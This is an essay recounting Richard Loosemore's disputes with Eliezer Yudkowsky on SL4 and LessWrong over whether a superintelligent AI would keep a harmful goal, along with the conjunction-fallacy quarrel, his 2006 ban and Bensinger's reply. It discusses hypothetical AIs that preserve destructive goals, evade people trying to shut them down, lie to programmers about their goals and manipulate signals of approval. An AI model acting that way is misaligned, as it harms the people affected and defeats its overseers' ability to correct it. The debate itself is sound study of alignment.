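# Richard Loosemore's dispute with Eliezer Yudkowsky and "The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip"

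## The SL4 mailing list and the 2005 argument over AI motives

Richard Loosemore and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a very intelligent machine could pursue a disastrous goal without ever reconsidering it. Loosemore, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher, held that the best-known stories of AI catastrophe describe a machine too incoherent to be highly intelligent. Yudkowsky, who had co-founded a research institute that worked on advanced AI, held that intelligence alone would not prevent such a catastrophe. People now know the dispute mostly through Loosemore's 2014 paper "The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip". The nanny is an AI that is told by its programmers to make people happy and then forces everyone onto a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure. The dispute began in 2005 on the SL4 internet mailing list.

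Yudkowsky ran SL4, a mailing list about advanced future technology. The name is short for "shock level four", the top of a scale he had devised for how startling a technology is. In 2005 he was in his mid-twenties and, according to the Future of Life Institute (2015), largely self-educated. He had founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with money from two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins. Brian Atkins also wrote to the list, and Loosemore stated the core of his case in response to one of Atkins's objections. Loosemore had no such tie to the institute. Yudkowsky banned him from SL4 in August 2006.

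The institute worked on an idea from the statistician I. J. Good, who predicted in 1965 that machines clever enough to make themselves cleverer would keep finding improvements and leave human intelligence far behind. According to the Future of Life Institute, Yudkowsky's goals in 2000 reflected the optimism of the time about AI, and he was not yet focused on its dangers. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues write that the institute's later aim was to lower the risk that such an "intelligence explosion" would end in catastrophe.

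### Seed AI, Friendly AI and the utility function

That process starts with a seed AI, a limited AI that improves its own design until it becomes far more capable. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed building one by 2010, and preferably by 2005. It was meant to improve itself until it could "decide what to do next".

A year later, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote at near-book length about how to make sure an advanced AI decided well. "Friendly AI" is his name for an advanced AI whose goals reliably serve human values. He defined the term by behavior, as actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, and left open what inside the machine would produce them. He ruled out any design that depended on the AI staying unintelligent or believing something false, since a machine that keeps improving would outgrow both. He also wanted a Friendly AI to be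 sensitive to what its programmers intended. Sceptics liked to tell of an AI that is asked to solve a famous problem about prime numbers, then turns the solar system into computer hardware and kills everyone in the process. Yudkowsky answered that everyone who hears this story recognizes the behavior as unfriendly, and that an AI that fully understood how people make that judgment might need no compromises in its design.

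*Novamente goal system*, a March 2002 SL4 post about a different AI project, describes Yudkowsky's scheme for holding an AI to its purpose as a hierarchy of goals with Friendliness at the top. The AI pursues any other goal only as far as it believes that goal helps with the top one.

A common way to make this exact is with a utility function, which gives every possible state of the world a number. The AI acts to make that number as high as it can. The stock example is an AI whose function counts only paperclips, which the LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2003. At a roughly human level of ability, this AI might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them, or start manufacturing them. It would also work to increase its own intelligence, because a more intelligent machine makes more paperclips, and eventually it would try to use the material that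 people and their cities are made of.

Now suppose this AI considers rewriting itself to care about people. It expects a million paperclips if it leaves its goal alone and a hundred if it makes the change. It has to compare the two futures using its current function, which counts paperclips, so the first future scores higher and the AI leaves its goal alone. The function it would have had after the change doesn't affect the comparison. The AI can be intelligent, understand how it works, and know that a programmer typed the goal in on a whim, and still make this choice.

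### Loosemore's argument

Loosemore thought a real mind would not work like that. He posted a first version of his argument to the list, and on 17 August he answered a batch of similar objections in *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)* (Loosemore, 2005).

Loosemore began by assuming that anyone building a seed AI would have to give it an intellect and, underneath that, a motivation system, which determines what the intellect feels driven to do and what gives it pleasure. In his account the default motive is curiosity, without which the machine would do nothing. He said that as a cognitive scientist he had reasons to think this division necessary, but he did not give them in the post and admitted that he was taking the point as given. He asked his readers not to dismiss it as naive anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human traits into machines. Someone else on the list met the same objection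 a year later, after asking what goal an "infinitely plastic mind" would adopt once it had learned all it wanted to know. The reply, in *Re: What would an AGI be interested in?*, was "You're anthropomorphizing", along with advice to read *Creating Friendly AI* in its entirety.

Loosemore next distinguished being subject to a motive from thinking about that motive with a full understanding of how it works. A hungry physiologist, for example, is subject to hunger but can also think about what hunger is and where it comes from. He believed that people who argued about AI kept confusing the two, and that this caused many fruitless debates.

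He then asks the reader to imagine being a newly built AI. You read widely, including about motivation systems in humans and machines. You can introspect as people do, but you can also inspect your own blueprint. There you find one motive, curiosity. You like how it feels, but you know that the feeling comes from a module somebody installed, so you begin to wonder what other pleasures would be like. You don't desire compassion, for example, because nobody built that desire into you. You are only speculating about motives you could install, and you could install any, even one that made paperclips your greatest joy.

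At this point, Loosemore said, the AI moves from asking what feels good to asking what it would like to find pleasurable. He thought the first time an AI asked this would be the turning point in the solar system's history, and he suggested calling that moment the Rubicon.

Loosemore argues that the AI would see two kinds of possible motive, which he names after the infinite series in mathematics that either converge on a limit or diverge. In his account, the universe contains a few fragile, highly ordered sentient beings, including the AI, and a vast amount of disordered junk. A divergent motive could so consume the AI that sooner or later, by intent or by accident, it wipes out all sentient life. His examples are making paperclips, axe-murder and total amorality. The convergent choice is to install compassion for sentient beings and let it limit every later experiment with motives. An AI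 that does this has pretty much made sure that it, at least, will not end sentient life. Nor can the AI stay neutral, because an AI without morals has put no limits on its later choices and might destroy everyone through negligence.

Loosemore expected the AI to choose compassion. It would understand that its thinking and feeling were the products of the sentient beings who came before it, and so it would side with them. He wrote that an AI faced with the choice and with "no criteria either way" would be "slightly inclined" towards the convergent option, though this was not a law of nature.

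He applied the same reasoning to an AI that starts out violent. As it learned about itself, it would discover that it could switch off the violence, and then face the same decision. An AI that never became lucid enough to notice this was not on its way to superintelligence, and would behave erratically in the laboratory until someone shut it down. This argument anticipates his later claim that a badly designed AI would repair itself. He also argued that the first compassionate AI would shut down all rivals with nastier motives until it could redesign them.

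### Atkins's objection and the anger example

Atkins thought the argument didn't explain why an AI would step back from its motives. He granted that an AI might have complete access to its own goal system and understand it completely, but he argued that any wish to change that system would have to come from the system itself. He asked where, in running its software, an AI that wants only paperclips would decide to override that goal, and answered, "It simply won't, because that isn't what it wants."

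Loosemore replied that Atkins had confused two levels. He agreed that understanding does not add a new motive to the system, but said it "can effectively override a hardwired module". He used himself as an example. Under stress he sometimes lost patience with his son and shouted, and afterwards he regretted both the shouting and having an anger module at all. He would have switched the module off for good if he could. He thought this wish came "from pure self-knowledge" rather than from a new motive. He argued that an AI past that threshold of understanding, and able to switch its own modules on and off as he could not, would end up with motives that its starting ones probably did not determine.

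Loosemore's example is honest and familiar, but it does not show what he needs it to show. He is right that no new motive appeared when he regretted shouting. He already loved his son and presumably wanted to be a patient father, but anger overrode those motives for a few minutes at a time. Self-knowledge helped him identify which part of himself was to blame. A man with the same insight into his temper who did not care about the boy, and who found that shouting got results, would understand his anger module just as well and keep it. Self-knowledge therefore cannot be the whole source of Loosemore's wish to be rid of his.

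David Hume made this point in the eighteenth century, when he argued that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without a desire. It had also come up on SL4 before. Bill Hibbard posted a *SIAI critique* to the list, disputing the institute's guidelines on Friendly AI. When someone defended the guidelines as being about minds that derive their own values, he replied that values can only be derived from values. Yudkowsky's mature position includes the same idea. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quotes a list of Yudkowsky's claims, including that intelligence can serve any compact goal, that AIs are "not automatically nice", and that moral internalism is false. Moral internalism is the view that seeing what is right is enough by itself to give you some motive to do it. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and found the rest too full of jargon to judge.

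So Atkins is right about the case he described. The paperclip machine has only one goal, so unlike Loosemore, it has no second motive to side with against the first. Loosemore in effect conceded this difference when he called the paperclip monster a red herring and a "very different beast" that has no self-knowledge. But Atkins had stipulated that the machine has access and understanding, so removing them changes the example.

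Part of Loosemore's reply holds up. In a mind with several conflicting motives, reflection can change which of them prevails, so its initial motives may be little help in predicting where it will settle. If people build AIs like that, the calculation about the million paperclips is a poor guide to what those AIs will do. Whether people would build them that way was an engineering question, and nobody on SL4 in 2005 had a working AI to offer as evidence.

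### Choosing without criteria

The Rubicon has a similar difficulty. Loosemore insists that the AI has no feelings either way when it reaches the Rubicon and is free to decide what will feel good. The AI can see clearly that one choice is safe for sentient beings and the other is not, but to count that as a reason, it must already care about sentient beings, or at least about itself as one of them. The comparison with infinite series obscures this, because a series converges or diverges whatever anyone thinks of it, whereas Loosemore sorts motives by what they do to sentient life. An AI that permanently gave itself a love of paperclips would have limited its future choices as firmly as one that chose compassion.

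Loosemore's positive reason, that the AI owes its mind to sentient beings, is also insufficient. Humans owe their minds to natural selection, but very few conclude from this that they should have as many children as possible. Curiosity, the one motive he allows his AI, might help. A universe with people in it is more interesting than one full of junk, though a curious machine might prefer to keep those people as specimens.

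Yudkowsky had once been more optimistic than Loosemore. In a December 2004 message to SL4, *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2004) mentioned how mistaken he had been, earlier in his life, about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. Eight months later, on Yudkowsky's list, Loosemore defended a weaker version of that belief, that superintelligences would be slightly inclined toward benevolence.

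### Guarantees

The weaker version is easier to believe but less comforting. Loosemore put no figure on "slightly inclined". If it meant odds of 60 to 40, the AI would have a 40 percent chance of making the choice that puts all sentient life at risk. On his account there is no second try, because the first AI determines the outcome for all the others.

People close to the institute wanted far more than that. In September, Michael Wilson (2005), speaking for himself and to a lesser extent for the institute, said in *RE: Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?* that the design of an AI must allow a certain amount of strong prediction. Loosemore thought this was out of reach, for reasons drawn from the study of complex systems. In these systems, many simple parts interact and adapt, and the whole shows regular patterns that nobody seems able to derive from the rules for the parts. His example,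 in the posts gathered in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (Loosemore, 2006), is Conway's Life, a game on a grid where each cell lives or dies according to how many live neighbors it has. The rules take a few lines but produce many moving and self-renewing shapes, and Loosemore believed that no formula would ever produce the list of shapes from the rules. He argued that a machine that learns its own concepts from the world would be a system of this kind, so the institute's methods could not give an absolute guarantee of Friendliness.

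Yudkowsky did answer him directly on a related matter, the institute's preference for Bayesian reasoning, which revises probabilities by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Loosemore had said that such reasoning only approximates real intelligence. Yudkowsky offered to bet that if Loosemore named three subtleties of intelligence, Yudkowsky could describe how an ideal Bayesian reasoner would handle them "given infinite computing power". Loosemore retorted that the ancient astronomers could have said as much for their epicycles, the circles upon circles that let them fit any planet's path while being wrong about what moved it. His objection was reasonable, since you can infer little about how a finite machine will behave from what one with infinite power could do. But his own evidence was a trend among the systems that complexity researchers had looked at, and he conceded in a postscript that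 a full Bayesian AI might be an exception.

As a remedy, Loosemore proposed experiments. He wanted software that would let a researcher build a hundred different designs for a mind, feed them all the same data and compare the results within a week. Wilson (2005) objected in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal* that nobody could invent designs that quickly unless the designs were very simple or very similar. By then, in October, the argument had become heated. Loosemore had dismissed the work on Friendly AI as "armchair speculation", and Wilson answered that formal theories take years of work on cruder ones, and that he could see the institute making steady progress.

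The argument from complexity also raises a problem for Loosemore's own post of August 2005. If nobody can predict a learning machine's behaviour from its parts, it is hard to see how he could know that it would lean towards compassion. But he ruled out only absolute guarantees and said that "other indications of Friendliness" were a different matter, so the slight inclination towards compassion would have to be one of those indications.

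## The 2006 quarrel over the conjunction fallacy, and the ban

By May 2006 the disagreement about Bayesian reasoning had returned to SL4, this time through a psychology experiment. Members were discussing whether it was fair to criticize the futurist Ray Kurzweil and others for the probabilities they gave to future events. Yudkowsky posted part of a chapter he had recently written on the errors people make in judging global risks. The excerpt was about a question that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had put to 142 students at the University of British Columbia.

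The students read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students then chose which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the feminist bank teller.

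That answer breaks the conjunction rule, that "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone. Suppose 20 of 1,000 women who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, and 15 of those 20 are active feminists. The chance that Linda is a bank teller is then 20 in 1,000, and the chance that she is a feminist bank teller is 15 in 1,000. Changing the numbers can't reverse the order, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call the mistake the conjunction fallacy. It matters for forecasting because each detail added to a story about the future makes it less probable, though often more convincing.

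### Loosemore's reply

Loosemore (2006) answered on 3 May, in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, that the students had probably understood a different question. People are good at filling in what a speaker leaves out, so a listener offered a choice between "bank teller and feminist" and "bank teller" will quite likely take the second to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. In the example above, the students would then be comparing 15 women with 5, and their answer would be right. Loosemore thought the strictly logical question was bizarre in ordinary talk, because anyone who meant it would add that Linda might or might not be active in the movement.

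Yudkowsky's chapter also described an experiment that this explanation doesn't fit. One group of students judged how likely it was that a massive flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. Another group judged the chance of a California earthquake that caused a flood with as many deaths, and gave higher estimates. Neither group saw the other's question, so the students could not have interpreted one question by contrast with the other. Loosemore suggested that the first group thought of ordinary floods, could not recall any that had killed so many, and so gave low estimates, while the second group took the link between earthquake and flood as given and estimated the chance of a deadly earthquake. He said this was only a possible explanation that needed testing, and that someone might already have tested it.

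Loosemore cared about the experiments because of what people might conclude from them about minds. He agreed that people are bad at strict probability calculations, but he thought the mental mechanisms that interfere with those calculations are usually more useful than the calculations themselves. In his view, an AI researcher who believes that thought is, or should be, built on probability judgments, and that the human mind is badly designed, might never notice evidence to the contrary. Such a researcher would look for proof of human irrationality and overlook the mechanisms an AI needs.

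Loosemore accepted criticism of futurists whose arguments strictly depended on a conjunction and who miscalculated its probability. But he said that many forecasts offer several partly independent lines of argument. This is a fair point, since several separate reasons to expect an outcome make it more probable. The step from Linda to AI is much weaker. A machine that reasons by probabilities might work well even if the students had misread the question, and it might be impossible to build even if they had blundered.

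### The wording experiments

Yudkowsky replied that the "not a feminist" reading was an old hypothesis that experiments had refuted many times, and told Loosemore to read the literature. Tversky and Kahneman had tested that reading in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the paper that reported the 85 percent. They asked 119 new students to rate each statement separately, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 9 (extremely likely). A person who rates statements one at a time has no reason to treat them as mutually exclusive. Even so, 82 percent gave the feminist bank teller the higher rating.

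They also tried almost the wording that Loosemore would propose 23 years later. Another 75 students rated the statement that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Of these students, 57 percent still rated the feminist bank teller higher, 16 percent rated her lower, and the rest gave both the same rating. The 57 percent should be compared with the 82 percent, because both groups used the rating scale. The clearer wording helped many students, as Loosemore would have predicted, but more than half still broke the rule.

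Tversky and Kahneman suspected that even the clearer wording swayed some students, who took "whether or not" as a hint that Linda leaned slightly toward feminism. When they gave each version to different people, the average rating was 3.3 for the plain bank teller, 3.9 for the "whether or not" version and 4.5 for the feminist bank teller. The first two statements are logically equivalent, so the phrasing was affecting the answers. Loosemore could have used this result if he had known of it.

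The experiment with doctors is harder for him to explain. Tversky and Kahneman gave physicians short case descriptions, such as a woman with a blood clot in the lung, and asked them to rank symptoms by probability. The instructions reminded them that a patient could have more than one of the conditions. A patient with a clot in the lung typically has shortness of breath but very rarely has partial paralysis. Across five cases of this kind, an average of 91 percent of the doctors ranked the unusual symptom together with a typical one as more probable than the unusual symptom alone. The experimenters later asked 62 of the doctors whether they had taken a listed symptom to be the patient's only one or one among several. Sixty said one among several, so they had made the mistake without reading a "not" into the options.

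Some changes to the question's format did reduce the error sharply. In a question about a health survey, 65 percent of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. The figure dropped to 25 percent when the question asked how many of 100 men were in each group, and to 11 percent when students also had to estimate how many were over 55. This supports Loosemore's general view that the form of a question matters a great deal. But counting people makes it easier to see that one group lies inside the other, and it doesn't remove a hidden "not". The drop in errors therefore suggests that people who got the original question wrong had overlooked how the groups were related.

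Loosemore and Tversky and Kahneman nearly agreed about the flood. The average estimates were 2.2 percent for the flood and 3.1 percent for the earthquake and flood together. Tversky and Kahneman explained the gap much as Loosemore did: the second question reminded people of a cause they had not thought of. They also called a difference between groups a conjunction "error" and kept the word "fallacy" for cases where one person compares both statements. At least one group still misjudged the odds, because a flood from any cause must be at least as likely as a flood caused by an earthquake.

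The same thing happened with professional forecasters at a 1982 congress in Istanbul. One group's average estimate of the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 was 0.14 percent. A separate group gave 0.47 percent for a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. Yudkowsky had a similar danger in mind when he brought up the conjunction fallacy in a discussion of futurists.

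Later readers kept returning to Loosemore's explanation. One person who commented on Yudkowsky's later LessWrong post *Conjunction Fallacy* reported having read an implied "not" into a similar question about a man named Bill. So the misreading does happen, but the experiments show that it cannot account for most of the errors. *Seq Rerun Conjunction Controversy*, a summary of another of Yudkowsky's posts, advises anyone with a new interpretation of a famous experiment to ask how the experimenters ruled it out. Loosemore had offered a new interpretation but left others to check whether the experimenters had ruled it out.

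Psychologists still disagree about what causes the conjunction fallacy. Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that many such errors come from the way experimenters phrase their questions. Others think people follow the rules of probability, but random noise in their reasoning can make them judge "A and B" more likely than A. Both explanations are more charitable to the students than the one Yudkowsky relied on, and neither requires the students to have taken the question to imply "not a feminist".

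### The die

By late August the argument had moved to another of Tversky and Kahneman's questions. A die has four green faces and two red ones, and someone will roll it 20 times. You choose one of three sequences and win $25 if it turns up on successive rolls:

1. RGRRR
2. GRGRRR
3. GRRRRR

Each roll has a 2/3 chance of green and a 1/3 chance of red. At any given position, the first two sequences therefore have these probabilities:

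- RGRRR: (1/3)⁴ × (2/3) = 2/243, or about 0.82 percent
- GRGRRR: (2/3)² × (1/3)⁴ = 4/729, or about 0.55 percent

Since 2/243 equals 6/729, the shorter sequence is 50 percent more likely than the longer one. Over all 20 rolls, it appears at least once about 12.5 percent of the time, against about 8 percent for the longer one. GRGRRR is just RGRRR with an extra G in front, so RGRRR appears whenever GRGRRR does. Yet 65 percent of the 125 students who played for real money chose GRGRRR.

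Loosemore also chose the longer sequence. He wrote that he had forgotten the point of the experiment and tried it on the spot. He was rushing and noticed that the proportions of green and red differed, but not that the first sequence was shorter. He defended the kind of thinking that had led to his choice, though he never claimed that the longer sequence was the better bet. He argued that the mechanisms that interfere with logic in such cases may be parts of a powerful and adaptive system, without which the mind could not work at all.

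On 25 August Yudkowsky answered that this was the standard result, with its standard interpretation. Psychologists say that people judge by representativeness when they ask how well something fits their expectations instead of how probable it is. Two rolls in three should come up green, so a sequence with more green looks more typical of this die. Loosemore had described himself judging this way and presented it as an objection to the theory.

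Yudkowsky was right about that. Loosemore's explanation of Linda also doesn't work for the die, since nobody would take a bet on RGRRR to mean RGRRR with no green just before it. Yudkowsky later used the die in *Conjunction Fallacy* to answer the suggestion that students misunderstand the word "probable", since the bet doesn't use that word.

But the two men disagreed less about what can be learned from such errors than their tone suggests. Loosemore thought the researchers saw human thinking as rationality corrupted by mistakes. Yudkowsky replied that they study the mistakes to find out which mental shortcuts produce them, and that the shortcuts often give useful results. Tversky and Kahneman had similarly written that the mechanisms behind our errors also produce our correct judgments, and that studying errors doesn't mean calling people inept. So Loosemore was largely arguing for a view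 the field already held. The two men still disagreed about whether someone designing an AI should copy the shortcuts or replace them, and an experiment on students with a die can't settle that.

### The researchers Loosemore named

Loosemore also said in his defense that he had discussed these matters at length with the psychologist Mike Oaksford, and to a lesser extent with Nick Chater. He added that in 1987 he had extensively analyzed the work of Philip Johnson-Laird, who studied how people reason. He said that Oaksford, Chater and several others disagreed with Yudkowsky's account, and that Yudkowsky could therefore hardly be presenting the mainstream conclusions of a science.

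Yudkowsky looked up two of the names, Oaksford and Johnson-Laird. He found no papers by either man on heuristics and biases, the field that Tversky and Kahneman founded, and concluded that Loosemore had no idea the field existed.

That conclusion goes too far, because it rests on only two of the eleven people Loosemore had named. Yudkowsky may have been right about those two if the field is defined narrowly, but their work was closer to the Linda problem than he suggested. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study by Johnson-Laird and Peter Wason, in which people who failed an abstract logic problem often solved a familiar version, and compare that result with their own. Barbara Mellers, also on Loosemore's list, had published experiments on the Linda problem in 2001, in which she acted as referee between Kahneman and one of his critics, Ralph Hertwig.

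Still, naming these researchers did little for Loosemore's case, because he said they agreed with him but cited no experiment of theirs that supported his reading of the Linda problem or justified his choice of sequence. By then the two men were mostly arguing about whether Loosemore knew what he was talking about.

### The ban

The next day, 26 August, Loosemore reposted his May reply to the list as the ninth part of his collected writings, under the heading "What Happens When Humans are Not Perfectly Rational?" He left the argument unchanged, including the remark that maybe somebody had already done the experiment, although Yudkowsky had by then told him more than once which book to look in.

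This account of the ban relies on later recollections, most of them from a 2012 argument on LessWrong. Loosemore said he offered to submit the dispute to an outside expert, whom anyone could propose, and to accept the expert's verdict. He said Yudkowsky announced that he was banning him from the list only after this offer, and soon afterward told everyone else to drop the subject.

Some people looking back in 2012 thought the offer made Loosemore look worse. One called it obnoxious to ask for an adjudicator in a scientific argument, especially when losing. This seems harsh, since Kahneman had agreed to a referee in his own dispute over the same problem, and by August neither Loosemore nor Yudkowsky was likely to persuade the other. An expert would probably have sided with Yudkowsky on Linda and the die, but might also have told him that Loosemore's reading was more relevant than he thought.

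### The 2012 accounts

The argument on LessWrong began in the comments on an essay by Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had criticized the Singularity Institute at length. Loosemore commented that Karnofsky had not gone far enough. He said that when he raised technical objections in 2005 and 2006, he faced a series of attacks, ending in "a tirade of slanderous denunciations" from Yudkowsky and then the ban. He said the institute's supporters had used the episode against him ever since. He called the institute a cult-like community that ruthlessly suppressed dissent.

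Luke Muehlhauser, who by then ran the institute, had clashed with Loosemore on Facebook that April, after Loosemore complained that LessWrong had consigned his comments on another subject to the trash. Muehlhauser replied that readers had voted the comments down, which hid them behind a link that anyone could click. He called the complaint misleading "to the point of being dishonest", and compared it to the dishonesty that he said had led to the ban. Loosemore answered that there had been no dishonesty in 2006, and that Yudkowsky had taken his words out of context. He also said that when Muehlhauser repeated the exchange on LessWrong, he left out the part where Loosemore gave his evidence.

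Former members of SL4 were divided over the quarrel. One thought Yudkowsky was basically correct on the science but considered the ban "more than a little bit disproportionate", because another member had misunderstood arguments about mathematical logic for years and stayed on the list. A second, who had seen many of the emails, granted that Loosemore was undiplomatic but said Yudkowsky had dismissed him as a stupid troll, which he obviously was not, instead of addressing his arguments. This member recalled that list traffic fell for months afterwards, probably out of disgust, and that many people moved to a new list started by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Someone else pointed out that people often withdraw from a forum after a public row, whoever was at fault.

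Yudkowsky's explanation was that the other troublesome member, unlike Loosemore, had never lied about his credentials. In his view, Loosemore had claimed, obviously falsely, to be an experienced cognitive scientist who knew all about the conjunction fallacy. But on 25 August 2006, before he accused Loosemore of lying, Yudkowsky had accused him only of ignorance. He wrote that he would not accuse Loosemore of bluffing, because a man who doesn't know that a field exists can't know that he is ignorant of it.

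The evidence for the more serious charge, that Loosemore lied about being a cognitive scientist, is thin. He made a textbook mistake and did not recognize it as one, so he clearly did not know this literature well. But as one commenter observed, people forget obvious things in heated arguments, and some cognitive scientists are incompetent. By 2012 Loosemore was teaching mathematics, physics and cognitive neuroscience to undergraduates at Wells College in New York State, and he had academic publications on related subjects. Another reader, who went through the whole 2006 debate, thought he mostly knew what he was talking about but was "somewhat dishonest, or at least extremely imprecise" in how he put things.

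Loosemore made his larger claim, that the community suppressed dissent, directly below a counterexample. Karnofsky's essay was a long attack on the institute, and LessWrong readers had voted it up heavily. Loosemore replied that the institute wanted the money Karnofsky controlled and so treated him with deference. That might explain why the staff were polite, but most of the voters did not work for the institute. Muehlhauser added that Yudkowsky had suggested him as the institute's director despite their long and deep disagreements.

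Loosemore had some grounds to complain about how he was treated. One commenter noticed that somebody seemed to have voted down all of Loosemore's old comments regardless of content. But Loosemore also made himself easy to dislike. In the same discussion he called one critic "Idiot of the Week" and said he now visited the site only to be entertained by its irrationality.

The ban is the best evidence Loosemore had against Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky was his main opponent and also decided who could post, and he used that power to end an argument he was mostly winning. One commenter thought that someone involved in a dispute should not have that power, or at least should not use it. The ban was poor moderation, but Loosemore offered no other example of Yudkowsky banning a critic.

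## "The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence" and Rob Bensinger's reply

Loosemore returned to arguing about AI on 28 November 2012, when the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank, published his essay "The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence". In it he attacked the story of the dopamine drip, which people used to explain the danger of AI. By his account, Muehlhauser had told the story on a radio show, describing an AI that sincerely believes it has done what its programmers asked.

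Loosemore answered that a machine this confused could not be dangerous, because it would never have become powerful. If it couldn't tell "maximize human pleasure" from "put all humans on an intravenous dopamine drip", it would miss most other subtle facts about the world too. It might not know that a million amps through its circuits would destroy it, or which end of a weapon to point at an enemy.

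Loosemore's argument depends on the AI's confusion spreading to other subjects. A chess program is excellent at chess and hopeless at everything else, so one absurd mistake doesn't prove general stupidity. But the AI in the story also has to outwit people who are trying to switch it off, which means understanding what they want and how they will react. It is hard to see how it could do that and still believe that people on a dopamine drip had got what they asked for. Loosemore's argument is therefore a good one against a machine that has misunderstood its instructions.

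It has also lasted. In a 2023 public debate on AI risk, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell applied the phrase "the fallacy of dumb superintelligence" to the example of an AI that is told to fix climate change and eliminates humans as the source of the carbon. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, a LessWrong post from that October, treats her intuition as one of the main reasons people disagree about the danger.

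### Knowing and caring

Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong writer who later worked for Yudkowsky's institute, replied in September 2013 with "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". He imagined asking a superintelligence to fulfil his values and ending up in a heap of ashes. A superintelligence couldn't have been too stupid to understand him or too weak to help, and nobody had built it to hate him. He thought people overlooked another explanation, that it understood him perfectly but had never cared what he meant.

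Bensinger distinguished what an AI knows from what its utility function rewards. If the function simply counts dopamine in human brains, the AI can know that its programmers would object, but this knowledge doesn't change its score, just as it wouldn't for the AI that counts paperclips. In this version the nanny has misunderstood nothing, so Loosemore's argument about confusion doesn't apply.

Bensinger then considered three ways to make an AI safe:

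- work out how meaning works in general, and program the AI to follow what people's instructions really mean
- work out how preferences work in general, and program the AI to discover and satisfy ours
- work out what humans prefer, and write that into the AI directly

He took Loosemore to be suggesting the first, and doubted it was a shortcut. "Meaning" might be thousands of separate problems, and understanding an instruction such as "be friendly" might require most of what the other two routes require. Even an AI that understood an instruction could carry it out dangerously if it didn't care about the speaker's unstated wishes.

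Bensinger's main objection was that a superintelligence could work out what its programmers should have written, but they have to write the seed AI before the superintelligence exists. They could try telling the seed to adopt better values once it can understand them. But they would have to code that instruction too, with criteria for recognizing better values, and if the criteria were slightly wrong, the AI would pursue the wrong goal. Bensinger said that finding code that made an AI care about its programmers' true intentions would amount to solving the problem of Friendly AI, so it was no way to avoid the problem.

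He also expected seed AI to come before a solution to Friendliness, because far more people worked on AI than on Friendliness and intelligence is useful for nearly any goal. Researchers can also improve intelligence a little at a time, whereas an AI with half-good values that edits itself may well make those values worse.

### Goal X and goal Z

Loosemore said Bensinger had missed the point. He denied arguing that an AI too dumb to understand an order to be friendly is too dumb to be dangerous. He said his target was an imaginary AI that could outwit the whole human race and yet think it was making people happy while every one of them told it to stop. He argued that anyone who believed a machine could be so incoherent in one area and brilliant in all the others had to prove it.

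The denial is hard to reconcile with his essay, which was about what the machine "could not understand". But arguing that the AI would be incoherent is better than arguing that it would be stupid, and he went on to state the argument more carefully. In his final version, an AI tells its programmers that its goal is a certain class of results, X, and describes X in detail. They look at its goal code and agree that it fits the description. Later, the AI announces that the code requires an action that violates everything it had said about X. Loosemore added that the goal code would obviously contain a check comparing the outcome of each plan with the description of X. If the two conflicted, the AI would treat the code as defective and shut it down for adjustment.

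Another LessWrong member retold the story with a different beginning. In this version, the AI's real goal was Z all along, and the code was too complicated for the programmers to fully understand. The AI may have lied about X, not yet been smart enough to describe its own goal, or given a simplified version because the full one would have taken days. The shocking action fits Z perfectly.

Loosemore replied that he was only following a scenario that others had set up, in which the AI is sincere. He also said that the check was part of goal X, so the AI would want to carry it out as much as it wanted anything else, and would have no reason to get around it. His critic saw little use in discussing an AI that sincerely had goal X, because giving it that goal was the hard part.

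Loosemore and his critic used the word "goal" differently. Loosemore meant what the AI and its programmers had agreed on in words, and his critic meant whatever the code made the AI pursue. For years, the best methods available to an AI that counts dopamine might be good food, medicine and company, and its behavior would match the agreed goal in every test. If it then invented the dopamine drip, Loosemore would say it had violently contradicted its goal, while his critic would say it was doing what it had always done, with a better tool.

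Loosemore was right that an AI that really had goal X, including the check, would stop before it attached the drip. His critic agreed that the behavior would be incoherent if the goal was X. But Loosemore didn't explain how to give the machine goal X instead of Z. The check has the same problem because, as another commenter pointed out, somebody has to decide which inconsistencies matter. If the standard is too strict, the AI shuts down whenever it tries something new, and if it is too loose, the check misses some disasters.

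On the other hand, Loosemore had fairly described a weakness in the story as he had heard it, in which the AI sincerely but falsely believes that people on a dopamine drip are happy in the sense its programmers meant. Bensinger was defending a better story, in which the genie has no such false belief.

A commenter called Juno_Watt came closest to joining the two arguments by proposing an AI directed to understand English and to obey the instruction "be friendly". It would fill in the details of friendliness as it learned the language, and people could test it along the way. Bensinger objected that a powerful AI could manipulate any simple sign of success, such as smiles or statements of approval. Juno_Watt granted that programmers would have to make the AI value their true intentions, but called this "hardly a fatal objection". By this point the two commenters more or less agreed on what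 someone had to build but disagreed about how hard it would be.

### Language models and the order of learning

Bensinger's argument about timing assumes that programmers write the goal first and the AI comes to understand people later. Developers build large language models in the opposite order. They first train a model to predict enormous amounts of human text, which teaches it what people mean by words like "happy" and "harm". They then train it to follow instructions, often by rewarding answers that people rate highly.

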